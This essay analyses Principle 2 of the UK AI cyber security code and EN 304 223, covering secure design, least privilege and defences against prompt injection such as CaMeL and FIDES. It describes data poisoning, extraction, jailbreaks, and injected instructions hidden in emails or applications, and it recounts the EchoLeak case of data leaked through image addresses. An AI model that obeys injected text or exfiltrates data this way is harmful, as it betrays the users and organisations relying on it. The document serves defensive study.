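# Designing AI systems for security as well as functionality and performance: Principle 2 of the UK AI cyber security code

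## What the principle says and where it came from

Principle 2 of the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is titled "Design your AI system for security as well as functionality and performance". For organisations that build or run AI systems, this means in practice thinking about attackers before anyone builds anything, when they decide whether they need an AI system, choose suppliers, and settle which data and other systems the AI can reach. The Code is voluntary, and its thirteen principles cover the life of an AI system from design to disposal. Principle 2 belongs to the design phase. The Code covers attacks on AI systems but not the use of AI to attack others, which other policies address.

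### Why security needed a principle of its own

A buyer can see within minutes whether a chatbot answers questions and how fast. It is much harder to see whether the chatbot would reveal customer records to someone who phrased a request cleverly, and a sales demonstration won't show it. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the May 2024 consultation paper that contained the first draft of the Code, reported a survey of 350 UK businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it. Of these businesses, 39% did not expect AI companies to build particular security features into their products, and another 33% were unsure. The survey also found that 47% had no security practices of their own specifically for AI. It covered only seven sectors, and DSIT warns that it does not represent businesses in general, but it suggests that customers put little pressure on sellers to make AI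 products secure.

Working quickly also gives sellers a reason to put off security. The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) published jointly with British, American and other agencies, warn that security often becomes secondary when development is fast, as it is in AI. Customers may never notice the money that a company does spend on security. DSIT hoped that a shared baseline would change this by letting developers advertise their security and letting buyers check it.

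Both documents favour a remedy called secure by design, in which the maker of a technology builds security in from the start instead of leaving it to users or to later repair. The main argument for putting the burden on the maker is that users know less about the risks. An AI product may combine one company's model with another's data and a third's software, and the Guidelines say that users usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks in such a chain. The maker of each component should therefore take responsibility for what happens to users further down the chain, make the safest settings the default, and tell users about any risk it cannot remove. The Guidelines say that this takes significant resources throughout a system's life but should avoid costly redesigns later, though they give no figures.

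The UK had taken this approach before, publishing a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer products in 2018. Mandatory requirements under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act later built on that code.

### How AI differs as a target

Secure by design is a general idea, and DSIT was already preparing a separate code for ordinary software. The case for an AI code rests on weaknesses that ordinary software lacks or has in a milder form. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, whereas a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, and a language model also takes in instructions and information through the same channel, as text. An attacker can exploit both facts. The kinds of attack below follow the definitions in Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the companion document that DSIT commissioned.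 The examples are invented but use the sort of system that the guide describes.

- Data poisoning means putting malicious data into the material from which a model learns. A criminal who slipped doctored transactions into the training data of a bank's fraud detector could teach it to ignore one pattern of theft.
- Prompt injection means giving a language model text that makes it act against the intentions of its operator or user. An applicant could hide a line in a planning application that tells the council's chatbot to reveal other applicants' details.
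- Extraction means getting the model itself, or the data behind it, out through its answers. A rival could put thousands of questions to a commercial model and train an imitation on the replies, or an outsider could question a law firm's model until facts from confidential cases emerged.

All three are hard to fix afterwards, which is the best argument for addressing them in the design. The Code says that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all. Extraction can happen through the same interface that paying customers use, so the operator cannot just close that interface. A chatbot that reads planning applications has to read text written by strangers, but its designer can limit from the start how much damage that text could do, for instance by keeping other applicants' files out of the chatbot's reach.

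It is less clear how common such attacks were when DSIT wrote the Code. A risk assessment that the department commissioned collected 22 examples, but only a few were real incidents, and the rest were demonstrations that an attack could work. In 2024, then, there was more evidence that these attacks were possible than that attackers were using them. The same research found weaknesses in every phase of the AI life cycle and broadly similar threats across different AI technologies. The second finding supports the Code's use of one set of principles for systems as different as a fraud detector and a chatbot.

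### From the Guidelines to a European standard

The title of Principle 2 comes from the Guidelines, published on 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work. Sources disagree on the number of endorsers, mainly because they count different things. CISA counts 23 organisations. The NCSC's launch post, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* by Claire W, lists the two lead agencies and 21 others, which gives the same total. DSIT's consultation paper counts 18 countries, including the UK and the US. The Code refers to 19 "international partners", which fits the list of agencies without the British and American ones.

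The Guidelines list four items under secure design:

1. raise staff awareness of threats and risks;
2. model the threats to the system;
3. design the system for security as well as functionality and performance;
4. consider security benefits and trade-offs when selecting an AI model.

The item on designing for security asks a provider to weigh its threat model (its account of who might attack, how and with what effect) alongside functionality, user experience, performance, and legal and ethical requirements. It then gives a long list of examples covering outside suppliers, limits on what the AI can do in other systems, and safe default settings. The item on model choice says, among other things, that a simpler and more transparent model may have advantages over a large one that is hard to interpret. Both items use the second person to describe what a good provider does ("you apply least privilege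 principles"), and neither separates requirements from recommendations.

DSIT's draft of 15 May 2024 turned this advice into numbered provisions with "shall" and "should", and merged the two items into Principle 2. The principle kept the title about security, functionality and performance, and below its opening provisions DSIT reprinted the Guidelines' list of points on model choice almost word for word. DSIT turned the Guidelines' examples about interaction with users into a separate Principle 4, so the 2023 item covers more than the principle that now has its title.

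The draft also said that Principle 2 applied primarily to System Operators, meaning those who embed or deploy an AI system in their infrastructure. This fitted poorly with secure by design, which puts the first responsibility on whoever makes the technology. It was also odd because four of the draft's seven numbered provisions named Developers, the organisations or people who create a model or system.

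DSIT consulted from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses, of which 108 answered the question on this principle. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 85% of the 108 supported including it, 9% opposed it and 6% did not know. Support for the draft's other principles was similar, ranging from 83% to 90%. The most frequent comment was a request for new provisions. Many respondents also wanted changes to the draft's provisions on audit trails and external software libraries. DSIT recorded complaints that several other principles were too burdensome, but did not list this among the themes for this one.

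These figures show that people interested in AI security accepted the principle, but they give little indication of how many developers meant to follow it. Anyone could respond, and people who answer a government consultation on AI security probably care about the subject already. A trade body with hundreds of members counted as one response, as did a single academic.

In response to the consultation, DSIT added Developers to the heading and added a provision, now 2.2, that AI systems must withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure. Only a few respondents had suggested this provision, but it is the broadest requirement in the principle. The draft had required documentation, limited permissions and checks on suppliers, but had not included a general requirement that the finished system should withstand an attack.

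DSIT also moved the passage on model choice from the Code to the Implementation Guide, to keep the Code's level of detail consistent. Little of it appears there under provision 2.1, where Sotiropoulos tells organisations to cover the model's complexity, architecture and number of parameters in their risk assessment, and refers them to the NCSC's documents for more. This seems a real loss, because model choice had its own item in 2023 and the seven provisions of Principle 2 do not mention it.

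DSIT had always meant the Code to become an international standard, and submitted it to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It then put the text through its procedure for full European standards, which gathers comments through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). ETSI adopted the resulting standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. When ETSI (2026) announced the standard in January 2026, it gave the same justification as DSIT, that AI carries risks that traditional software does not.

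The procedure changed Principle 2 very little. The provisions are now numbered 5.1.2-1 to 5.1.2-7, "your AI system" in the title has become "the AI system", and an external provider should now follow the standard instead of the Code. One definition still refers to expectations that "the voluntary Code" has placed on Developers, a leftover from the British text. A more useful addition, outside the principle, is a note that the standard's Developers can be "providers" under the EU's AI Act and its System Operators can be "deployers". This helps companies match their duties under the standard with those under the Act.

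ETSI gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025. The UK government promises on the web page for DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to update the Code to mirror the European text. The page still listed no update in May 2026, but the delay hardly matters for Principle 2 because its wording is so similar in the two texts.

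### Who has to do what

The Code divides the AI supply chain into roles, and one organisation can hold several. A shop that builds a customer chatbot on another company's language model is a Developer, because it creates an AI system, and also a System Operator, because it deploys one. The company that made the underlying model is a Developer too. Data Custodians control the permissions for, and the integrity of, the data that a system uses. The draft called them "data controllers", but DSIT dropped the term because it already has a meaning in data protection law. The Code also defines End-users and Affected Entities, but Principle 2 sets no requirements for them. A business that sells models without developing or deploying them probably falls outside the Code.

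In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. No organisation has to adopt the Code, but DSIT expects any that seeks to adhere to it to meet at least every "shall" provision. An organisation that skips a "should" provision can still say that it follows the Code.

The table condenses the seven provisions and shows where each stood in the draft.

| Provision | Who acts | What it asks | In the draft |
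|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | System Operator and/or Developer | Assess and document the need for the system, its security risks and the remedies | 2.1 |
| 2.2 | Developers and System Operators | Make the system withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure | new |
| 2.3 | Developers | Keep an audit trail, including models, datasets and prompts | 2.2 |
| 2.4 | Developer or System Operator | Check external components for AI-specific risks | 2.3 and 2.7 |
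| 2.5 | Data Custodians | Match the system's use to the sensitivity of its training data | 2.4 |
| 2.6 | Developers and System Operators | Grant only the permissions that the system's function needs | 2.5 |
| 2.7 | Developer or System Operator | Carry out due diligence on external providers | 2.6 |

Nearly all of Principle 2 is worded as a requirement, using "shall". The two exceptions are sub-provision 2.5.1, on encouraging employees to report security risks, and the part of 2.7 which says that an external provider should itself follow the Code. An organisation that has done its due diligence can therefore meet Principle 2 in full while buying from a supplier that does not follow the Code.

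The Code is not intended for academics who create and test AI systems only for research, provided that nobody is going to deploy the systems, and EN 304 223 repeats this exemption. The exemption is less clear for a system that begins as research and later becomes a product, because provision 2.1 places the assessment at the point when a team decides whether to create the system, and the team has already made that decision. Neither document explains how the team should meet the provision late.

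## Deciding whether a task needs AI

Provision 2.1 requires a System Operator, a Developer or both to "conduct a thorough assessment" as part of deciding whether to create an AI system. They must determine and document the business requirement or problem, the associated AI security risks and the strategies for mitigating them. DSIT does not define "thorough", set a format for the assessment or say who should read it.

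### Three versions of the question

The wording changed twice between 2023 and 2025, and each version permits a firm to do something different. For example, a hypothetical retailer wants a chatbot to tell customers where their parcels are, although a web page where they enter their order number would do the same job.

In the Guidelines, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies expect a provider to be "confident that the task at hand is most appropriately addressed using AI". A retailer that thinks the web page would work better fails this test. No other version compares AI with other ways of doing the task. But the Guidelines are only advice, and the agencies don't ask the retailer to write down why it is confident, so a manager's preference for chatbots could be enough to pass.

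In its draft, DSIT asked System Operators only to determine and document the business requirement or problem. The retailer could have written "customers want to know where their parcels are" and started building without mentioning the web page or any attack.

The final Code added the assessment, which covers risks and mitigations. The retailer now has to record, for instance, that a stranger might get the chatbot to reveal someone else's orders, and what it will do about that risk. It may still build the chatbot even if it notes in the same document that the web page would be safer and cheaper.

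The phrase "deciding whether" implies that a firm might decide against AI. Sotiropoulos reads it that way in the Implementation Guide and warns that a firm that never asks whether it needs AI may end up with an unnecessary or unsuitable system. But firms can meet the Code without following the Guide, so comparing AI with other methods, once an explicit test, is now only a suggestion.

### Why an unneeded model is a security problem

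Sotiropoulos lists an "increased attack surface" among the consequences of not asking whether a task needs AI. The attack surface is all the places where an attacker can try to get in or interfere. An AI system adds several to those of ordinary software: the training data, the model file, the connection to the model's supplier and every document the model reads. ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, made the same point in a paper for the February 2025 Paris AI summit and recommended a dedicated risk analysis for AI deployments.

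A firm that adds a language model now may never be able to close the security gaps later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the NCSC, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with a technique that prevents the database from treating a visitor's text as a command. No equivalent exists for a language model, which only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text it is given. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that a task may be unsuitable for a language model if the risk that remains after every precaution is too great. If he is right, the decision under provision 2.1 is a firm's one chance to avoid the risk altogether, since later work can only reduce it.

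Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, predicted that engineers would use language models as "general-purpose hammers" because that is easier than working out which specialised AI suits the task.

A smaller model is not always safer. A firm that trains its own small model has to collect and protect the training data, while a firm that rents a finished model does not, and a large supplier may have a better security team than the firm does. Because the safer choice depends on the case, there is good reason to require an assessment instead of banning large models for small jobs.

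### Choosing a model

A firm that does need AI still has to choose a model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list six groups of factors to consider, but DSIT left these out of the final Code. The Centre and its partners mostly refer readers to a separate NCSC document for the effects on security, so the right-hand column below gives each group's likely connection to security.

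| Factor | What to look at | Why it matters for security |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Architecture and number of parameters (the values a model learns) | A model that needs more training data is harder to check for poisoning |
| Fit | Suitability for the task, or ease of adapting the model to it | Adapting a model by further training can put the firm's own secrets into it |
| Explainability | Whether people can interpret and explain the outputs | Staff can investigate a suspicious result |
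| Training data | Size, integrity, quality, sensitivity, age, relevance and diversity | Doctored data corrupts a model, and sensitive data can leak from it |
| Hardening | Whether to train the model on sample attacks or use privacy techniques | Both make attacks harder, at some cost |
| Provenance | Where the model, data and tools came from | A firm that installs a tampered component installs the tampering too |

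These factors can conflict. For example, more diverse training data may make a model more reliable but also bring in more personal information. The agencies don't say how to weigh the factors against each other. They tell providers to decide based on their threat model and to revisit the choice as research advances.

Whatever the firm picks will probably do more than the task needs. Provision 3.1.2 therefore requires Developers to manage the security risks of "superfluous functionalities". DSIT's example is a multimodal model (one that handles several types of data, such as text, images and sound) in a system that uses only one type. An attacker might hide instructions in an image sent to a text chatbot, even though customers never need to send it images. The draft had covered models with "multiple functionality", and DSIT narrowed this to functions that the system doesn't need.

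Sotiropoulos suggests that the builder of a text chatbot block its speech functions, and that a company selling a multimodal model offer a separate text-only connection. This works well for images and sound, which a developer can cut off completely, but less well for abilities within text. A general language model that sorts emails can also write code and follow a stranger's instructions, and the developer can filter those abilities but can't easily remove them. Starting with a smaller model avoids much of this work. Provision 3.1.2 does not require a smaller model, because a Developer can "manage" a risk and keep the function.

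### What the Implementation Guide suggests

Sotiropoulos applies provision 2.1 to four scenarios.

- **Chatbot.** If the job is simple summarisation or sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), the organisation should consider a task-specific algorithm, because a large language model brings extra complexity and risk. Its risk assessment should concentrate on the internal data that the chatbot uses, on abuse, and on the legal and reputational damage from misleading answers.
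- **Fraud detection.** Where the company must be able to explain decisions, it should prefer a simpler model to an opaque deep-learning one. The suggestion is a gradient boosting model, which typically combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The company should also score its risks on a standard template and consult experts on financial regulation.
- **Large-model provider.** The company should check that its business case really requires advanced multimodal abilities, and take account of the law in each market where it plans to sell.
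- **Open-access model.** A small organisation building a specialised model, for instance for legal work, should compare two routes. Adapting an existing model is faster but may mean sharing sensitive data with that model's provider. Building from scratch gives more control, but the organisation must then protect the training data itself, with measures such as encrypted storage.

The expected paperwork varies with the size of the organisation. Sotiropoulos refers the chatbot's owner to the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, while the small open-access team can describe its method on a wiki page.

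This advice is practical, but it mostly compares one kind of AI with another. Only the "task-specific algorithm" could be something other than AI, and none of the four examples shows an organisation deciding not to use AI. The gradient boosting suggestion is also more about explaining decisions than resisting attack. A fraudster can still test such a model with small transactions to learn what it lets through.

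### A council's inbox

A hypothetical council receives 1,000 emails a week and wants to sort them into eight categories, such as planning, housing, benefits and waste. It tests three methods on a week of old emails that staff have already sorted. A supplier offers a fourth method that does more than sort.

Fixed rules send any email containing "bin" or "recycling" to the waste team, and similar rules cover the other teams. They route 780 emails correctly. Staff can read the rules to see why an email went to the wrong team, and there is no model to poison or steal. Residents can still influence where an email goes by choosing their words, and the mail software still has its ordinary weaknesses. The council should record the problem, the trial result and the effect of errors, which is that clerks forward 220 emails a week by hand. If the council can accept that extra work, it doesn't need AI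 for this task.

A small classifier, trained on past emails that staff had categorised, gets 920 right because it has learned from many ways of phrasing the same request. It can only output one of eight labels, which limits what an attacker can gain. But the council now has training data to protect. Someone who tampered with the labels could train the classifier to misfile complaints, and someone who obtained the model might recover details from residents' letters. A sender could also find wording that makes the classifier choose the wrong label. The record should cover who can change the labels, when the council retrains the model, and whether it should remove health or benefits details from the old emails before using them for training.

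With a language model rented from an outside company, the council labels 940 emails correctly and doesn't have to train anything. The model can handle rambling emails and other languages. However, every email now goes to the supplier. Any email can also contain a prompt injection, such as a line of white text with an instruction to label it as an urgent housing case. If the council's software rejects every reply except the eight labels, the worst result of an injection is a misfiled email. The council should explain in its record why labelling 20 more emails correctly than the classifier did justifies sending residents' emails outside. It should also accept in writing that injection will remain possible, and list the functions it has blocked, such as reading images.

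The supplier's fourth version also lets the language model edit case files, for instance to update an address. This saves the most staff time, but a stranger's email could then redirect someone's benefit letters or close a complaint. In an earlier post on building with language models, the NCSC advised organisations to design a system so that they can accept the "worst case scenario" of whatever it is permitted to do. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Residents cannot edit case files, so a model reading their emails shouldn't be able to either. The record should show this version as rejected, or describe a different one in which the model proposes a change and an officer decides whether to make it.

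Provision 2.1 would not stop the council from building the fourth version anyway. But how the council describes the task matters later, because provision 2.6 limits an AI system's permissions to those "required for functionality", and provision 3.1.2 covers only superfluous functions. A task described as "improve how we handle correspondence" could justify almost anything, whereas "sort incoming email" gives the council no grounds for letting the model access case files.

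### The Data Custodian's part

Whoever controls the council's old emails is a Data Custodian. Provision 2.1.1 requires a Developer to include its own Data Custodian in internal discussions of the system's requirements and data needs. The draft did not limit this to the Developer's own staff, and DSIT narrowed it because the wording seemed to require talks with outside organisations. A Developer that trains on another body's data therefore no longer has to include that body in these discussions.

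Provision 2.5 comes closer to a veto than anything in provision 2.1. Under it, Data Custodians "shall ensure" that the system's intended use suits both the sensitivity of its training data and the controls that protect the data. If the council's custodian thinks that benefits letters are too sensitive for the classifier, somebody has to change the plan to meet 2.5, not just write down the concern. But the Code does not give the custodian the power to make colleagues change it.

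The provision also refers only to data that the system "was trained on". The council's rented language model reads residents' emails but has never trained on them, so it falls outside the literal wording. Sotiropoulos fills part of this gap by telling chatbot builders to review use cases and access policies with the Data Custodian, even though they use another company's model. For a large-model provider, he recommends sign-off by a board that includes legal and data protection experts, but a small team just names an acting custodian, who may end up judging their own project.

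### Switching on a feature

Suppose a firm's office software gains an AI assistant that can summarise staff emails, and the IT manager turns it on. In ordinary English, the supplier created the AI system, not the firm, so on this reading provision 2.1 does not apply to the firm.

There is a case for reading "create" more broadly. Provision 2.1 names System Operators, and DSIT says that organisations using only third-party AI components are likely to be System Operators. If "create" means only building, the provision is of little use to them. The firm could also be said to create a new system when it connects the assistant to its mailboxes. The broader reading fits the provision's purpose better, but the plain wording supports the narrow one. ETSI kept "create" in EN 304 223, although it widened the definition of System Operators to include those responsible for ongoing maintenance.

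Other provisions cover most of the danger. Provision 3.1.1 calls for threat modelling whenever someone implements or updates a setting, and Principle 2 separately requires checks on suppliers and limits on permissions. None of these provisions requires the firm to consider whether staff need the summaries. The 2023 Guidelines did recommend that providers weigh the business benefit of each new setting against its security risks. And if the supplier turns the assistant on in an update, nobody at the firm makes a decision that provision 2.1 could cover. A cautious firm would write a short assessment whenever an AI feature gains access to its data, whoever built the feature.

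### Can a firm comply on paper alone?

A firm could meet provision 2.1 by filling in a form, and a consultant could sell much the same assessment to many clients. DSIT set no level of risk at which a firm must reject AI, so a firm whose honest assessment found serious risks and few benefits would still meet the provision and could go ahead with AI.

DSIT said in its consultation response that it added no more detail to the Code because it "did not want to make it prescriptive" and because respondents supported the existing level. That support was weaker than DSIT suggests. Of the 107 respondents who answered a question about the draft as a whole, 45% thought it detailed enough, which DSIT calls a majority, while 32% did not and 23% didn't know. Even among those who said yes and commented, the most common request was for more detail.

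Penketh (2024), in *submission to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, quotes Steve Sands, chair of the information security group at BCS, the British professional body for computing. Sands wanted a mandatory code because a substantial part of the market would ignore a voluntary one.

DSIT's reply is convincing as an argument against a fixed threshold, because an error rate that is tolerable in a parcel-tracking chatbot could be dangerous in a hospital, and any number would soon be out of date. It is less convincing against the more modest demand that firms record which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Such a rule would not prescribe any technology or level of risk, and one sentence in the Guidelines came close to it.

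A dated assessment still has some use. After an incident, it shows what the firm knew before building the system, and customers can ask to see it before buying. But someone has to check its quality. Sotiropoulos left the methods for verifying compliance to standards bodies and the certification industry, and ETSI refers readers of EN 304 223 to TS 104 216 for guidance on evaluating systems against the standard. ETSI has also announced a report on generative AI with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. Its listed topics include deepfakes, confidentiality and copyright, but not whether a task needs AI.

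## Setting security requirements at design time

The rest of Principle 2 applies once a firm has decided to build an AI system, and covers how the firm designs the system, what it records and whom it buys from. Provision 2.2 requires Developers and System Operators to design and implement the system to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure".

In the Implementation Guide, Sotiropoulos turns this into a design document. The team works out who might attack and how, picks a standard control for each threat, and writes a test case for checking each control later. The document should also explain how staff will notice an attack and how the system will recover from a failure. For a fraud detector, the threats include poisoned training data and transactions that criminals have designed to evade the model. A large-model provider also has to consider jailbreaks,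 prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A small team can write a simpler version using a public catalogue of threats.

### What "withstand" can mean

In provision 2.2, DSIT doesn't say how many attacks a system must withstand, or how strong they might be. The sensible reading is that a system must limit the harm from attacks and recover from them. DSIT accepts in provision 3.4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a firm applies, and Sotiropoulos justifies provision 2.2 by the need to assume that some attacks will get through. If systems had to withstand every attack, none that feeds strangers' text to a language model could comply, because prompt injection has no complete fix. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes developers' defences against it as ongoing work. But the Code doesn't define how much protection is enough, and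 a customer learns little from a supplier's claim to meet 2.2.

Blocking a high percentage of attacks in testing is not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt injection works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. A filter that catches 90% of the attempts that would have worked lowers the rate to 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success is still 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Sending 500 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. Real attempts aren't independent. The same text may fail every time, which helps the defender, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

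In his NCSC post on prompt injection, David C puts limiting the damage from an attack ahead of blocking it. He warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. He also warns against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Developers can make attacks harder, but not impossible, by marking outside text as data or training a model to give priority to its real instructions.

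He prefers to think of a language model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker could get direct use of every tool the model can reach, and should put the limits in ordinary software, which enforces them whatever the model produces. Such limits work as well on an attacker's 500th attempt as on the first, whereas a filter only changes the odds that each attempt succeeds.

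### Records and staff reports

An operator can also limit the number of attempts by detecting them and blocking the attacker. David C expects attackers to need several tries to perfect an attack, so failed tool calls in a log may give early warning. With the figures above, blocking the attacker after 20 attempts would cut the chance of a successful attack from 99% to 18%.

Sotiropoulos suggests that a chatbot's audit trail under provision 2.3 include version control for the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), a log of any data used for further training, and a record of the documents retrieved for each query. If a council's chatbot starts giving strange planning advice, staff can then check whether somebody changed the prompt or a doctored document got into the collection. For critical systems with compliance requirements, he recommends storage that prevents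 anyone from altering records once they are written.

In its draft, DSIT asked for records of the "creation" of models, datasets and prompts as well as their operation. The final provision omits that word, although Principle 8 covers the origin of public training data. Principles 2 and 8 also seem inconsistent on prompts, because provision 2.3 appears to require a record of how they change, while provision 8.3 only recommends a log of changes to system prompts.

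Employees sometimes notice problems that logs don't record, such as a clerk who sees the same odd phrase in several replies. Under provision 2.5.1, which had no counterpart in the draft, organisations should encourage employees to report security risks. Sotiropoulos suggests a report template and a dedicated messaging channel for a chatbot, anonymous reporting for a fraud detector, and tickets on the work board for a small team. Organisations should also put "appropriate safeguards" in place, but the provision doesn't specify whether these should protect the system or the employee who reports a problem.

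### Components and suppliers

Provision 2.4 covers external components, such as a model, a dataset or a software library, and provision 2.7 covers the providers. Sotiropoulos has the team record each component's source, version and known flaws. The team should also compare checksums, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. The fraud-detection company should scan its base model for serialisation attacks, in which a model file runs hidden code when someone loads it, and keep approved models in an internal store. Under provision 2.7, firms ask their suppliers for evidence that they follow the Code. If a supplier has none, a small team reads its documentation and writes up what it finds.

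The draft was more specific on this point. It required "appropriate controls" on data sent to an outside API (the connection through which one program uses another), such as making users log in and confirm before sending anything sensitive. It also suggested scanning and isolating imported models, and checking that a library could not load an untrusted model in a way that lets it run arbitrary code.

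DSIT merged the provisions on APIs and libraries because respondents wanted wording that covered external components in general. The new provision covers more, including datasets, but it requires an assessment of the component, whereas the draft required a control on the data. A firm could assess its model supplier carefully and still let staff paste customer records into the chat window without a warning. The general duty in provision 5.4 to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access might cover this, but it doesn't mention outside services. The Guide's advice on provision 2.4 still includes scanning, but not isolation.

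### Least privilege

Provision 2.6, which restricts an AI system's permissions to those its function needs, does the most to limit damage. The firm must also assess the risks of those permissions. Sotiropoulos warns that an attacker may coerce an agent (an AI system that takes actions through other software), so the assessment should cover everything the model might do, not just what its designers expect. For a chatbot, the team lists every connection and permission and asks a security specialist what harm they could do together. The team also considers what would happen if the model used them in the wrong order.

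An email assistant shows how much one permission can matter. The table assumes that an attacker's email has already taken over the model.

| What the assistant may do | What the attacker can do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole mailbox and send email | Find confidential messages and send them out | Nothing |
| Read the whole mailbox and write drafts | Plant false or hidden text in a draft | Replies that go out unchecked |
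| Read only the message it is answering and write drafts | Tamper with one reply | Replies that draw on older emails |

With 500 attempts at a 1% success rate, the attacker can expect five successes in every row. In the first row, each success can leak data without the user noticing. In the second, the user must also send the bad draft for data to leak. If users catch nine out of ten bad drafts, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. In the third row, the model has no other emails to leak.

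Catching nine out of ten may be optimistic. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can encode stolen information in invisible characters, and that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

A system can also send data out through a feature that nobody thought of as a permission. In June 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. A stranger could email an employee a message containing instructions for the assistant. When Copilot later drew on that email, it could put internal information into the web address of an image, and trying to load the image would send that information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said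 that it had affected no customers. Removing the assistant's ability to send email would not have blocked this route.

DSIT's draft rule on permissions said that the accounts an AI system uses should have only the scope and privilege they need, and it mentioned fail-safes outside the system, including non-AI ones. The final provision omits both details. DSIT also replaced a requirement in the draft's Principle 4 for effective non-AI safeguards around a model's outputs with a recommendation for human oversight. Ten months later, David C told designers to concentrate on the kind of safeguards DSIT had removed. This looks like the most serious loss between the draft and the final Code, because a tired reviewer may approve a harmful action, such as sending an email, that software without the necessary permissions could not carry out.

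Later guidance on agents is stricter than provision 2.6. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published with British and other agencies, lists privilege first among its five groups of risks. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies would ideally confine agents to low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC's own advice cites EN 304 223 but adds a time limit, under which agents should have minimum access for the shortest time, with temporary credentials where possible.

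### Keeping instructions apart from data

Removing permissions has limits, because an assistant with none is useless. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that let a model keep its tools without letting strangers' text control them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. They describe six designs, several of which apply when a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss.

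An ordinary agent reads a calendar and then decides what to do next, so an entry written by a stranger can act as an instruction. The simplest fix is to make the agent commit to a plan, such as reading the calendar and then emailing the boss, before it reads any entries. A malicious entry can no longer add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a stronger design that uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answer is stored in a variable, such as VAR1, and the privileged model can refer to it only by name, as in "email VAR1 to the boss". Ordinary software fills in the contents when it sends the email.

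In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich take this further with a system called CaMeL. The privileged model writes a short program for the task, and the system tracks where each piece of data came from as the program runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) explains that CaMeL needs both parts because splitting the models stops an attacker from choosing the actions, while tracking the data stops untrusted or secret material from reaching places where it could do harm.

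The tracking uses labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a similar system called FIDES, in which each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy and blocks any call that breaks the policy.

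For some tasks, such as "if anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar", the planner still needs information from what a stranger wrote. FIDES can handle this by restricting the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker could force the wrong answer, and perhaps get a fake meeting into the calendar, but can't use a yes or no to send the planner a new instruction.

These designs do not stop every attack in practice. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested an attack that passes off false data as trusted data. The attack succeeded about a quarter of the time against CaMeL and about half the time against an undefended agent.

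### The price in usefulness

The FIDES researchers measured the effect on functionality using OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in four settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack. The averages give each setting equal weight.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
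|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

In a separate run with attacks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. None succeeded against either agent with the policy checks on, after the researchers reviewed the automatic scores by hand and removed misjudged cases. They used only one kind of attack, so the result does not show that the checks would stop other kinds. The security gain was large, but FIDES completed only about four tasks for every seven that the ordinary agent completed.

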